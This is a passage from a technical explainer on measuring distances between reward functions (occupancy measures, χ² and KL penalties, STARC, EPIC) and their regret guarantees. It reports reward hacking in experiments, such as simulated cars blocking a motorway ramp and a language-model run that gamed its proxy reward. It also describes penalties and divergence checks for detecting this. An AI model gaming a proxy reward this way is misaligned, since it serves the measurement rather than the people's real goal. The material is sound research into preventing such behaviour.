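|J(π) − J(π′)| = |Σ₍ₛ,ₐ₎ (d(s, a) − d′(s, a)) R(s, a)| / (1 − γ) ≤ max|R| × L¹ / (1 − γ)

because replacing every reward by the largest absolute reward can only increase the sum of absolute values. Laidlaw and colleagues prove this for rewards between 0 and 1. For πA and πB under R₁, the bound is 1 × 2 × 10 = 20, and the actual gap is 9.

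We can halve this bound by first subtracting ½ from every reward. Both returns fall by the same amount, so the gap doesn't change, but the largest absolute reward is now ½ and the bound is 10. In general, the gap is at most the range of the reward (highest minus lowest) times the total variation, divided by 1 − γ. If π and π′ are optimal policies for R and R′, this also bounds the regret of training on R′ instead of R. Unlike the bounds for L¹ and EPIC, it has no coverage ratio K, but we have to find both policies first.

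The bound applies to every reward function with the same highest and lowest values. It is exact, for example, for the reward function that gives 1 to every pair that π visits more than π′ does and 0 to every other pair. Total variation therefore measures how much the choice between two policies could matter under the reward function that separates them most, which may be far more than it matters under R or R′.

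### Occupancy and action probabilities

Comparing which actions the policies choose can understate how differently they spend their time. Suppose πA and πB would both stay in whichever room they found themselves in, so they differ only in the hall, where each spends 10% of its discounted time. The average difference in their action probabilities, measured as total variation, is only 0.1, even though they never spend time in the same room.

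Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate this with a car driving next to a cliff. Suppose two driving policies choose the same action everywhere except at one bend, halfway through a 1,000-step drive, where one policy turns the wheel towards the edge. Their actions differ at one step in a thousand, but the car is in a different place for the second half of the drive.

A guarantee about returns based on action probabilities needs an extra factor of 1/(1 − γ). In the two rooms this factor is 10, exactly enough to turn a difference of 0.1 into a total variation of 1. At γ = 0.99, the value Laidlaw and colleagues use in their simulated control tasks, it is 100. A limit on action changes strict enough to prevent a disaster may then leave little room for improvement.

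They prove this with a two-state environment. The agent receives no reward until it leaves the first state, then about 1 per step forever in the second. Suppose γ is 0.9999 and the reference policy leaves the first state with probability 1% at each step, so it spends about 99% of its discounted time in the second. A policy that never leaves receives no reward, yet its KL divergence from the reference policy is only 0.01. In the second state, one action gives slightly more reward than the other, and the reference policy almost always takes the worse one. Switching to the better action would be a harmless improvement, but it can make the KL divergence arbitrarily large.

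Laidlaw and colleagues then prove a more general result about penalties that grow with the divergence between action probabilities, where the divergence can be KL, χ² or any other in a broad family. For any such penalty, and any correlation below 1 between the proxy and the true reward, there is an environment where some policy does better on the penalised proxy reward but worse on the true reward.

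Language models are an exception. If a whole answer counts as one action, the divergence between two models' answers is also the divergence between their occupancy measures, because both models receive the same prompts. If each token counts as a separate action, the two KL divergences are still equal up to a constant factor, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. The usual KL penalty in RLHF therefore already penalises divergence in occupancy. The equivalence doesn't extend to robots, because a robot can usually reach the same position in several ways.

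### Recovering the policy

The occupancy measure over state-action pairs determines the policy in every state that the agent visits:

π(a | s) = d(s, a) / Σₐ′ d(s, a′)

For example, in the hall, πA spends 0.1 of its time going to A and none going to B, so it must always go to A. Its occupancy measure doesn't show what it would do in B.

Occupancy over states alone isn't enough. Consider two policies in the two rooms:

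| | Goes to A from H | Stays in A | Stays in B | Time in H, A and B | Return under R₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | 1/2 | 4/9 | 4/9 | 40%, 30%, 30% | 1.33 |
| Second policy | 3/4 | 1/9 | 7/9 | 40%, 30%, 30% | 0.33 |

The second policy enters A more often but leaves sooner, so it spends the same share of time there. R₁ rewards staying in A, which happens four times as often under the first policy, so comparing only state occupancies would miss a large difference in return. If rewards depend only on the state, policies with the same state occupancy have the same return, and the guarantee about returns also holds for state occupancy.

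### Near-ties and multiple best policies

The distance between best policies gives the right answer for two of the pairs that caused trouble earlier:

| | R₁ and R₂ | R₁ and R₃ | R₄ and R₅ | 0.01 × R₁ and −0.01 × R₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation between best policies | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 to 1 |
| Share of return range lost | 100% | 0% | 1% | 100% |

Shaping and scaling don't affect this comparison, because they don't change which policies are best. But by this measure R₄ and R₅ are as far apart as R₁ and R₂, even though training on R₅ instead of R₄ loses only 1% of the return range.

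To see why, we can start from R₁ and gradually raise the reward for staying in B. While that reward is below 1, πA remains the best policy and the distance from R₁ is 0. Just above 1, the best policy switches to πB and the distance jumps to 1. Raising the reward further, even to 1,000, doesn't change the distance. The returns of both policies change smoothly throughout, but only one policy is best at a time, except at an exact tie.

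How much a given distance matters depends on the gap g between the best return and the next-best return from a policy that always takes the same action in each state. Any policy's occupancy measure is a mixture of the occupancy measures of such policies. If the best one is unique, every bit of weight moved away from it costs at least g per unit, and so

return lost ≥ g × total variation

Under R₁, the next-best return is 0, so g is 9. A total variation of 1 then implies a loss between 9 and 10, which makes the distance informative about regret. Under R₄, g is only 0.09, so the same distance implies a loss between 0.09 and 10, a range so wide that the distance is nearly useless for estimating regret.

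When policies tie exactly for best, the distance isn't well defined. Suppose a reward function gives 1 for staying in either room. Two training runs on it could end in different rooms, and the reward function would then be at distance 1 from itself. The last column of the table has a milder version of this problem, because every policy that never stays in A is best for −0.01 × R₁. Exact ties are common. For example, a robot that has to get around a table may be able to go left or right equally quickly.

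Anyone using this distance should therefore train several policies on each reward function with different random seeds. If policies trained on the same reward function are as far apart as policies trained on different ones, the distance doesn't show any difference between the rewards.

A distance of 0 can also be misleading, because the comparison covers only the best policies under each reward function. R₁ and R₄ both make πA the best policy, so their distance is 0. But if someone locked the door to A, an agent trained on R₁ would have no reason to stay in B, and could lose all 8.91 of the return available under R₄.

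### Softened policies and sets of policies

One way to avoid the jump is to compare policies that favour better actions without always choosing the best. A *Boltzmann policy* chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × value), so a larger β makes it favour higher-value actions more strongly. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) uses the KL divergence between two Boltzmann policies as one of several ways to compare a guessed reward function with the true one.

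This can be applied to the two rooms if the agent chooses once between πA and πB and the returns are divided by the return range of each reward function. With β = 10, the softened policy chooses πA with probability 0.525 under R₄ and 0.475 under R₅, so the total variation between the two policies is 0.05. It is 0.99 for R₁ and R₂, and 0 for R₁ and R₃. Under Abdel Sadek and colleagues' definition, the KL divergence is about 0.005 for R₄ and R₅ and about 9.9 for R₁ and R₂.

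The remaining problem is the choice of β. With β = 1,000, the softened policies are almost identical to the best ones, and the distance between R₄ and R₅ rises back to nearly 1. Dividing by the return range is also essential. With raw returns and β = 1, the distance between R₄ and R₅ is 0.045, the same as between 0.01 × R₁ and −0.01 × R₁, although the first difference is harmless and the second is as harmful as possible.

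We could also compare all the best policies for each reward function instead of picking one. The shortest distance between the two sets would violate the triangle inequality, because the tied reward function would be at distance 0 from both R₁ and R₂, which are 1 apart. The *Hausdorff distance* avoids this. It finds the distance from each policy in either set to the nearest policy in the other, and takes the largest of these distances. The tied reward function is then at distance 0 from itself and 1 from R₁, which is a reasonable warning, since an agent trained on the tied reward function might go to B.

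This fixes ties but not near-ties, because the set for R₄ still contains only πA and the set for R₅ only πB. Including every policy within some tolerance of the best return fixes both. The Hausdorff distance between the sets for R₄ and R₅ falls from 1 with no tolerance to about 0.5 with a tolerance of 0.5% of the return range, and to about 0.01 with a tolerance of 1%. We can calculate these distances by hand for the two rooms, but with neural network policies, training finds only a few members of each set, and the Hausdorff distance could depend on a policy that training never finds.

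### Measuring the regret directly

We can measure how much return an agent would lose directly, instead of measuring the distance between policies. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call this loss the *best-response distance*. In their setting, an observer watches a person who is still learning what they like, and guesses that person's reward function after each action. The best-response distance is the total true reward lost by following the best policy for each guess instead of the best policy for the true reward function.

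For a single guess, this is the regret. We still need to divide it by the return range, because a loss of 0.09 could be harmless or total depending on that range. If several policies are optimal for the guess, the cautious choice is the one with the lowest true return.

Dividing by the range makes the measure depend on which reward function is the intended one. Training on R₂ loses 100% of R₁'s return range, but training on R₁ loses only 50% of R₂'s. This asymmetry is useful when one of the two is the intended reward function, but it means the measure is not a distance.

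Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a low best-response distance shows very little about the reward function itself. Suppose the person's average loss per action shrinks towards zero as they learn. In a problem with only one state, the observer can guess a reward function that favours whatever the person did last. Following these guesses means copying the person one step late, so the observer's total loss is at most the person's total loss plus 1. With several states, copying the person's last action in each state adds at most 1 per state to the total loss.

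The same observer can't reliably learn the actual rewards. A person who always takes the best action behaves the same way whatever the other actions are worth, so no method can keep the average error in the guessed rewards low for every such person. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that the KL divergence between Boltzmann policies has the same problem.

The result is better for people who keep making mistakes in a regular way. If a person's behaviour approaches a Boltzmann policy, how often they choose each action reveals how much they value it, and the observer's average error in the guessed values goes to zero. In the one-state case, this also requires fixing the sum of the rewards, because adding a constant to all of them doesn't affect the choices. The claim that the KL divergence can also be kept low for such people is still a conjecture. In the two rooms, R₁ and R₄ lead to the same best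 policy, but someone who sometimes makes mistakes would choose B much more often under R₄.

### Distance from a reference policy

The χ² penalty on changes in occupancy uses the same kind of distance, but to measure how far a policy has moved from a reference policy rather than how different the two reward functions are. The proxy correlates with the true reward on the state-action pairs that the reference policy visits.

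Laidlaw and colleagues also use the reference policy to define *reward hacking*. Hacking occurs when a proxy has a positive correlation r with the true reward, but optimising it produces a policy with a lower true reward than the reference policy. Requiring a positive correlation excludes the negative of the true reward, which isn't a reasonable proxy. A mediocre policy doesn't count as hacking if it is still better than the reference.

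In the two rooms, whether R₂ is a proxy for R₁ depends on the reference policy. Their correlation is 0.82 when the agent goes to A 99% of the time, zero when it goes there eight times in nine (about 89%), and negative when it goes there less often. A reward model learned from the reference policy's own data will usually be a proxy for the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if the model's mean squared error on those data is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, its correlation with the true reward is at least 1 − ε.

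Their theorem guarantees a higher true reward when the gain in proxy reward outweighs the χ² penalty, but only if the new policy stays within the state-action pairs that the reference policy visits. It assumes nothing about the dynamics or about how the two reward functions differ elsewhere.

The guaranteed improvement is limited, however. In units of the true reward's standard deviation under the reference policy, it is at most

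(1 − √(1 − r²)) / r × √χ²

When √χ² = 1, the guaranteed improvement is at most 0.27 standard deviations for a proxy with a correlation of 0.5 and 0.87 for one with a correlation of 0.99.

For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct two environments. In one, the theorem never guarantees an improvement above zero, even though some policy improves both the proxy and the true reward without visiting anything new. In the other, maximising the guaranteed improvement leads to the best policy. An evaluator can't tell from r alone which case applies, so experiments are needed to show whether the method works in practice.

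### The experiments on reward hacking

Laidlaw and colleagues estimated occupancy distances by training a neural network, called a discriminator, to predict which of two policies produced a state-action pair. A perfectly trained discriminator outputs the logarithm of d(s, a)/d₀(s, a), where d is the new policy's occupancy measure and d₀ is the reference policy's. They used this ratio to estimate χ² and to lower the reward on pairs that the new policy visited too often, then trained the policy further and repeated the process. The same technique could estimate the distance between two optimised policies in an environment with too many states to list.

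They chose environments where optimising the proxy was known to go wrong. In the traffic simulation, some self-driving cars learned to stop on the motorway ramp, which kept the average speed high on the motorway but prevented the cars behind them from merging. The glucose proxy measured the cost of insulin instead of the patient's health, and the pandemic proxy left out the political damage from restrictions. The reference policies imitated a standard model of human driving, an existing insulin controller, and a mixture of hand-written and real government strategies.

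The table shows the median true reward over five training runs, with each χ² penalty at its best strength. Higher values (closer to zero) are better.

| | Traffic (thousands) | Glucose (thousands) | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −72.6 | −12.26 |
| Proxy without a penalty | −57.4 | −599.0 | −29.57 |
| Penalty on action probabilities | −1.29 | −74.8 | −12.29 |
| Penalty on state occupancy | −2.18 | −54.3 | −10.68 |
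| Penalty on state-action occupancy | −1.15 | −47.5 | −11.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −43.4 | −2.65 |

All three penalties prevented the disasters that happened without a penalty. In traffic, penalising action probabilities worked almost as well as penalising state-action occupancy. Penalising occupancy had the clearest advantage in glucose control, where it achieved 86% of the possible improvement over the reference policy and penalising action probabilities achieved none. In the pandemic simulation, even the best occupancy penalty achieved only 16%.

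The comparison somewhat overstates how well every penalty works in practice, because finding the best strength required the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues also tried choosing the strength without it, by picking the one at which the distance from the reference policy drops most sharply compared with the next weaker setting. With a KL penalty on state-action occupancy, this rule worked well in traffic and the pandemic simulation. In glucose control, it gave −181.7, which is much worse than the reference policy, while the best strength gave −48.9. The rule did even worse with penalties on action probabilities, giving −459.9 for glucose and −55.1 for traffic.

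Stopping the unpenalised training at the best moment gave −9.18 in the pandemic simulation, better than any of the penalties. In the other two environments, it did worse than the best occupancy penalty. Finding the best moment also requires knowing the true reward.

The language model experiment compared only χ² and KL penalties, because penalising occupancy is equivalent to penalising action probabilities in that setting. A small reward model was the proxy, and a much larger one served as the true reward. The best scores were close, at 16.94 for χ² and 16.81 for KL, but χ² was more reliable. When another language model compared the answers with those of the reference model, answers from the five χ² runs won between 52% and 54% of the time. The KL runs ranged from 12% to 54%, because one of them ended in reward hacking.

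Laidlaw and colleagues also tested whether the distance could detect reward hacking during training. They divided each run into ten parts and counted a part as hacking if the policy had a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward than the reference policy. They then calculated how often a part with hacking had a larger KL divergence from the reference policy than a part without it. For KL divergence between occupancy measures, this was 100% in traffic, 99% in glucose control and 94% in the pandemic simulation. For KL divergence between action probabilities, it was 98%, 79% and 82%.

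These figures depend on the environments, since Laidlaw and colleagues chose ones where moving far from the reference policy usually meant reward hacking. Distance alone doesn't show whether a move is good or bad. If the reference policy goes to each room half the time, πA and πB each have a χ² divergence of 1 from it, but under R₁ one gets the highest possible return and the other gets nothing.

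## Comparing rewards over all achievable occupancy measures

Comparing only the best policies puts R₄ and R₅ as far apart as R₁ and R₂, because it ignores how well every other policy does. A fuller comparison would consider every policy's expected return under both reward functions. There are infinitely many policies, but their occupancy measures form a convex polytope. Expected return is linear in the occupancy measure, so its highest and lowest values are reached at corners of the polytope.

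### The set of occupancy measures

Most lists of numbers are not the occupancy measure of any policy, because an agent can't leave a state more often than it gets there. For every state s,

Σₐ η(s, a) = μ(s) + γ Σ₍ₛ′,ₐ′₎ P(s | s′, a′) η(s′, a′)

The left side is the discounted number of times the agent acts in s. On the right, μ(s) is the probability of starting in s, and P(s | s′, a′) is the probability that action a′ in state s′ leads to s. Arrivals happen one step after the action that causes them, hence the γ. In the two rooms, these *flow constraints* relate the six entries of the occupancy measure as follows:

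- going to A + going to B = 1 + 0.9 × (returning from A + returning from B)
- staying in A + returning from A = 0.9 × (going to A + staying in A)
- staying in B + returning from B = 0.9 × (going to B + staying in B)

For πA, the second line reads 9 + 0 = 0.9 × (1 + 9). Conversely, any list of non-negative numbers that satisfies the constraints is the occupancy measure of a policy. In each state, that policy chooses each action with probability proportional to its entry.

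Linear equations and inequalities define a region with flat sides, which is bounded here because the entries always add up to 1/(1 − γ). Such a region is called a *polytope*. Karwowski and colleagues note that it consists of all weighted averages of the occupancy measures of the deterministic policies (those that always take the same action in a given state), of which there are finitely many. Its dimension is |S|(|A| − 1), where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions, because there is one unknown for each state-action pair and one equation for each state.

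In the two rooms, the dimension is 6 − 3 = 3. There are eight deterministic policies, but what an agent would do in a room it never enters makes no difference, so only four occupancy measures remain. The polytope is a tetrahedron with these four corners:

| | πA | πB | Shuttle between H and A | Shuttle between H and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-zero entries | going to A: 1, staying: 9 | going to B: 1, staying: 9 | going to A: 5.26, returning: 4.74 | going to B: 5.26, returning: 4.74 |
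| Return under R₁ | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Return under R₂ | 9 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Return under R₃ | 8 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Return under R₄ | 9 | 8.91 | 0 | 0 |
| Return under R₅ | 8.91 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Each row's four returns determine the expected return of every policy under that row's reward function, because every other occupancy measure is a weighted average of the corners.

### The part of a reward function that matters

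The six rewards, one for each state-action pair, form a vector in six-dimensional space. The tetrahedron spans only three of those dimensions. The part of the reward vector that lies within those three dimensions makes some policies better than others, while the part perpendicular to them adds the same amount to every policy's return.

Potential shaping is exactly this right-angled part. If we multiply each state's flow constraint by Φ(s) and add the constraints up, we get

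Σ₍ₛ,ₐ,ₛ′₎ η(s, a, s′) (γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)) = −Σₛ μ(s)Φ(s)

The right side doesn't depend on the policy. Each state has one potential, so shaping accounts for three of the reward's six dimensions, and only the remaining three affect the differences in return between policies.

If rewards depend on the next state, there is more that doesn't matter. The agent chooses the action, but the environment chooses the next state, so a policy's return depends only on the average reward for each state and action. *S′-redistribution* changes a reward function R into R′ while keeping these averages:

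Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) R′(s, a, s′) = Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) R(s, a, s′) for every s and a

Replacing a reward of 10 for each accident at the faulty door with a reward of 1 for each attempt is an example of S′-redistribution. When each action has only one possible outcome, as in the two rooms, S′-redistribution can change only the rewards for impossible transitions. Of the 18 dimensions of a reward function over all transitions, S′-redistribution accounts for 12, shaping for three, and differences between policies for the remaining three.

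Skalse and Abate proved that, in a given environment, two reward functions order policies the same way if and only if some combination of potential shaping, S′-redistribution and multiplication by a positive number turns one into the other. Once we remove shaping and S′-redistribution, only the direction of the remaining reward vector affects the ordering.

### The largest gap in return

The simplest comparison over the whole set is the largest gap in expected return that any policy produces:

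max over π of |J₁(π) − J₂(π)|

To find it, we maximise η · (R₁ − R₂) subject to the flow constraints, do the same for R₂ − R₁, and take the larger result. Each is a *linear program*, which computers can solve efficiently without listing the corners. An environment with 32 states and four actions has 4³² deterministic policies, about 18 billion billion, but its linear program has only 128 unknowns and 32 equations. In a larger environment, we could train an agent on the difference between the two rewards, so that it looks for the behaviour on which they differ most.

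In the two-room example, we can read the largest gap directly from the corners. It is 18 for R₁ and R₂ (at πB), 1 for R₁ and R₃ (everywhere) and 0.09 for R₄ and R₅ (at πA and πB).

This measure gives a guarantee without requiring a coverage distribution. Skalse and colleagues show that if every policy's returns under R₁ and R₂ differ by at most u, then replacing one policy with another whose return under R₂ is at least as high loses at most 2u under R₁. For R₄ and R₅, the loss is at most 0.18.

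However, the gap of 1 between R₁ and R₃ is spurious, because it comes from the potential of the hall, which lowers all returns equally. The measure also depends on scale. 3 × R₁ ranks all policies the same way R₁ does, but its gap from R₁ is 18, the same gap as R₂ has. The gap between 0.01 × R₁ and its negative is only 0.18.

Two changes fix both problems. The first is to divide each return by the return range of its reward function, which gives J̃. The second is to replace the largest difference between J̃₁ and J̃₂ with the highest value of J̃₁ − J̃₂ over all policies minus its lowest value, so that any constant cancels. The result, the *normalised gap*, lies between 0 and 2. It is 1.5 for R₁ and R₂, 0 for R₁ and R₃, 0.02 for R₄ and R₅, and 2 for 0.01 × R₁ and its negative.

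The normalised gap limits regret as a share of the return range. If R₂ ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁, then J̃₂(π₂) − J̃₂(π₁) is not negative, and adding it gives

J̃₁(π₁) − J̃₁(π₂) ≤ [J̃₁(π₁) − J̃₂(π₁)] − [J̃₁(π₂) − J̃₂(π₂)] ≤ normalised gap

An agent trained on R₅ instead of R₄ can therefore lose at most 2% of R₄'s return range. It actually loses 1%.

### STARC

The normalised gap belongs to a family of distances that Skalse and colleagues call STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison). Each is computed in the same three steps.

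1. Canonicalise. Replace R with a standard version c(R) that is the same for all reward functions that differ only by shaping and S′-redistribution. The function c has to be linear, and c(R) may differ from R only in these two ways.
2. Normalise. Divide c(R) by its size, unless it is zero everywhere. Any norm will do, including the return range.
3. Measure the distance between the two results, using any norm or a measure that stays within constant factors of one, such as the angle.

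EPIC and DARD follow a similar recipe, but their first step removes only shaping, so they are not STARC distances.

One way to canonicalise is *Value-Adjusted Levelling*, or VAL. Choose any policy π, and let V(s) be its expected return when it starts in state s. Then

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)], where S′ is a random next state after action a in s

Averaging over S′ removes S′-redistribution. Shaping by Φ lowers V(s) by Φ(s), which cancels the change in R. The canonical reward is how much an agent gains or loses by taking action a once and then following π, instead of following π from the start.

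Let π be the policy that goes to A from the hall and stays in whichever room it is in. Under R₁, it has V(H) = 9, V(A) = 10 and V(B) = 0. The canonical reward for going to B is then 0 − 9 + 0.9 × 0 = −9. Under R₂, V(B) is 20, so the same move gets 0 − 9 + 0.9 × 20 = 9.

| Transition | R₁ and R₃ | R₂ | R₄ | R₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H to A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| H to B | −9 | 9 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| Stay in A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
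| A to H | −1.9 | −1.9 | −1.9 | −1.88 |
| Stay in B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B to H | 8.1 | −11.9 | −1.8 | −1.98 |
| L² norm | 12.26 | 15.04 | 2.62 | 2.73 |

If we divide each column by its L² norm and take half the L² distance between two of the resulting columns, we get √((1 − cos θ)/2), where θ is the angle between them. This is the Pearson distance formula with a cosine in place of the correlation. The cosine is −0.94 for R₁ and R₂, which gives a distance of 0.99. It is 0.996 for R₄ and R₅, which gives a distance of 0.04.

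Choosing a different policy changes some of these figures. The table also includes half the normalised gap and the *minimal* canonicalisation, which needs no policy and keeps only the part of the reward that lies along the polytope.

| | R₁ and R₂ | R₁ and R₃ | R₄ and R₅ | 0.01 × R₁ and −0.01 × R₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAL, policy that goes to A and stays | 0.99 | 0 | 0.04 | 1 |
| VAL, random policy | 0.69 | 0 | 0.008 | 1 |
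| Minimal canonicalisation | 0.59 | 0 | 0.006 | 1 |
| Half the normalised gap | 0.75 | 0 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Share of return range lost | 100% | 0% | 1% | 100% |

The zeros and ones would be the same for any policy, because equivalent reward functions always have the same canonical version and reversing a reward function always reverses its canonical version. The other values can change with the policy. A distance of 0.99 suggests that R₂ is almost the exact opposite of R₁, but both rank πA above shuttling. The angle between the parts that lie along the polytope is about 73°, while VAL with the first policy gives 160°. Anyone who reports a VAL distance should therefore report the policy too, and shouldn't compare distances computed with different policies.

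### Guarantees in both directions

With a useful distance, a small value guarantees low regret and a large value means that high regret is possible. Skalse and colleagues define both properties for a fixed environment, writing range(J₁) for the return range of R₁.

A distance d is *sound* if there is a constant U such that, for all reward functions R₁ and R₂ and all policies π₁ and π₂ with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁),

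J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × range(J₁) × d(R₁, R₂)

It is *complete* if there is a constant L > 0 such that, for all R₁ and R₂, some pair of policies with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁) satisfies

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≥ L × range(J₁) × d(R₁, R₂)

Completeness also requires d to be zero when each reward function gives all policies the same return. Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance is sound and complete, and that it is zero exactly when the two reward functions order policies the same way.

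The proof of soundness extends the argument about the largest gap. If two standardised reward functions are close, every policy gets similar returns under both, so preferring the wrong policy can't lose much. The proof of completeness uses a small ball inside the polytope, with the same dimension as the polytope and diameter e. Let θ be the angle between the directions of R₁ and R₂ along the polytope. If θ is at most 90°, the plane containing both directions includes two opposite points on the ball that have equal returns under R₂. The line between them is at right angles to R₂'s direction, so moving along it changes the return under R₁ by e × sin θ times the length of R₁'s part along the polytope. If θ is more than 90°, moving directly against R₁ raises the return under R₂, and the loss under R₁ is even larger. Two different directions therefore always allow some regret, and a wider angle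 allows more, up to 90°.

From these two properties, Skalse and colleagues derive a kind of uniqueness. Any two distances d₁ and d₂ that are both sound and complete satisfy

ℓ × d₁(R₁, R₂) ≤ d₂(R₁, R₂) ≤ u × d₁(R₁, R₂)

for some positive constants ℓ and u that don't depend on the reward functions. The reason is that the highest possible regret, as a share of the return range, lies between constant multiples of each distance. They conclude that nobody should expect to improve substantially on STARC.

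That conclusion is too strong for practical use. Two distances can satisfy this relation and still rank three reward functions differently, and the theorems don't give the size of the constants, which also depend on the environment. If an agent could hardly ever reach B, the polytope would be very thin in that direction. An unweighted L² distance would still count a disagreement about B in full, even though that disagreement could hardly affect any policy's return.

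For the normalised gap g, however, we can work out the constants. The highest possible regret, as a share of the return range, is between g/2 and g in any finite environment where neither reward function gives all policies the same return. The upper limit is the inequality above. For the lower limit, let p and q be the policies where J̃₁ − J̃₂ is highest and lowest. Moving from p to q lowers J̃₁ by some amount a and raises J̃₂ by some amount b, where a + b = g and either amount may be negative. If b is positive, we mix in a move from R₁'s best policy to its worst; if b is negative, we mix in a move from R₂'s worst policy to its best. Giving the added move a weight of |b|/(1 + |b|) ensures that J̃₂ does not fall, and the loss under R₁ is then at least g/(1 + |b|). Since |b| is at most 1, this is at least g/2.

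All these guarantees cover the worst case over any two policies that R₂ ranks in the wrong order, however unlikely training is to produce them. R₁ and R₄ have a normalised gap of 0.99, even though fully optimising either one leads to πA. R₄ ranks πB above a policy that goes to A 98% of the time and shuttles otherwise, so an agent that switched from that policy to πB would improve its return under R₄ but lose 98% of the return range under R₁. This loss is a real concern only if training could stop at πB. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of regret is fairly strong, and suggest that a weaker one might allow more permissive distances.

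### Why EPIC is not sound

EPIC has its own regret bound, but that bound uses the L² norm of R₁, while soundness requires a bound that uses the return range. S′-redistribution can make the norm arbitrarily large without changing the range. Skalse and colleagues use this to show that EPIC is unsound in every environment.

This construction can be reproduced in the two rooms with 0.01 × R₁ and its negative, which are as opposed as possible. Both functions get an added reward of 1 for choosing to stay in A and landing in B, which can't happen. Neither policy ordering changes, and training on the wrong reward function still loses 100% of the return range. But the added reward dominates both functions, so their EPIC distance, with uniform coverage, falls from 1 to about 0.015, or to about 0.00015 if the added reward is 100. With an added reward of 1, EPIC's regret bound still holds, but it allows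 a loss of about 10 when the whole return range is 0.09. The added reward doesn't change any STARC distance.

EPIC isn't complete either. Skalse and colleagues describe two reward functions that are zero except for one action in one state. One gives a reward of 1 if the action leads to state s₁ and a small positive reward if it leads to s₂, and the other does the reverse. Both reward taking that action in any environment, so they rank policies in the same order, but their EPIC distance is not zero. DARD has a similar problem. In an environment where the agent cycles through three states whatever it does, two reward functions that differ only on impossible transitions can have a positive DARD distance.

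There is a good argument for EPIC, though. Suppose someone rebuilds room A so that an agent that tries to stay there lands in B. The agent can now earn the reward of 1 that both functions share, which matters far more than their disagreement over 0.01. Under either function, the agent would go to A to collect that reward, so EPIC's small distance would be right. EPIC also lacks a lower bound on regret, but as Gleave and colleagues noted, no distance can have one that holds in all environments. STARC avoids this problem by fixing the environment.

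STARC has stronger guarantees, but its distance can miss differences between rewards that matter once the environment changes. The reward of 100 for going directly from A to B doesn't affect the distance until someone puts a door in the wall. Skalse and colleagues don't consider this a meaningful limitation, because an evaluator can compute the distance with the dynamics of the environment where the agent will be used. That works if the evaluator has access to that environment or a good simulation of it. If not, EPIC at least provides a single regret bound whose constant doesn't depend on the dynamics.

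### How well the distances track regret

Skalse and colleagues tested 223 measures in the experiment where EPIC and DARD tracked regret about equally well. The measures combined different ways of canonicalising, normalising and measuring distance. The environments were random, with 32 states, four actions and a discount of 0.95. Two random reward functions are almost always about equally far apart, so they also generated 16 steps on the way from one to the other. This gave 49,152 comparisons across 192 environments. For each comparison, they took the best policy for one reward function and calculated its regret under the other, as a share of the return range. They did this in both directions and averaged the two results.

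The table shows the correlation between distance and regret. The last row removes shaping as VAL does, but leaves S′-redistribution in place.

| Canonicalisation | L² norm for both later steps | Best choice of norms | Worst choice of norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.633 | −0.048 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.830 | 0.052 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.861 | 0.095 |
| VAL (STARC) | 0.856 | 0.873 | 0.707 |
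| VAL without averaging over next states | 0.782 | 0.876 | −0.044 |

(The table leaves out measures that skip normalisation. None of those had a correlation above 0.333.)

With the usual L² norm, VAL did better than the other methods, and changing to the L¹ norm in both steps raised its correlation from 0.856 to 0.873. Its clearest advantage is that it didn't fail with any choice of norms. Its advantage over the other methods at their best is small. DARD's canonicalisation reached 0.861 with different norms, and the highest correlation came from a measure that isn't a STARC distance. That measure used a norm that weights each transition by its probability, which Skalse and colleagues suggest has much the same effect as removing S′-redistribution, because impossible transitions get a weight of zero.

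Normalising mattered even more than canonicalising. VAL without normalisation had a correlation of at most 0.171, while normalised rewards without canonicalisation reached 0.633, probably partly because the random reward functions varied widely in scale. The test may also have been easier for EPIC than one using learned rewards, because moving from one reward function to another changed the rewards for possible and impossible transitions together.

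In a small environment, a STARC distance can be computed exactly in a reasonable amount of time. In a large one, VAL requires an estimate of V for a fixed policy, which a neural network can learn from that policy's experience. The norms can be estimated from random samples of transitions. None of this requires training a policy on either reward function.

Skalse and colleagues tried this in Reacher, the robot arm task, with a random policy and the L² norm. Their distances run from 0 to 2 because they didn't halve them.

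| Compared with the true reward | Expected distance | Estimated distance | Cosine implied by the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward with random shaping | 0 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| True reward plus a second, less important target | small | 1.26 | 0.21 |
| Random reward | about 1.41 | 1.38 | 0.05 |
| Negative of the true reward | 2 | 1.71 | −0.46 |

The estimates rank the reward functions correctly, but the values are wrong. An equivalent reward function is placed nearly halfway to the maximum distance. Skalse and colleagues attribute this to noise, which the calculation always counts as positive. They argue that it doesn't matter much for ranking reward functions, which is fair if the differences are this large. But an evaluator who measured 0.90 for a single learned reward function couldn't tell whether it was perfect or seriously flawed. EPIC and DARD avoid this error because their formulas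 cancel shaping directly, while VAL cancels it only as well as the network has learned V.

The theorems assume finitely many states and actions, so they don't cover Reacher. Their proofs use the fact that all norms on a finite-dimensional space are within constant factors of each other. In a continuous environment like Reacher, a reward function can be very large on a small region and still have a tiny average, so one norm can be close to zero while another is very large.

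### Unhackable proxies

The same geometry shows how hard it is for a proxy to be completely safe to optimise. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two reward functions R₁ and R₂ *hackable* if R₁ ranks some policy π′ above another policy π while R₂ ranks π above π′. If no such pair of policies exists, improving a policy according to one reward function can never make it worse according to the other.

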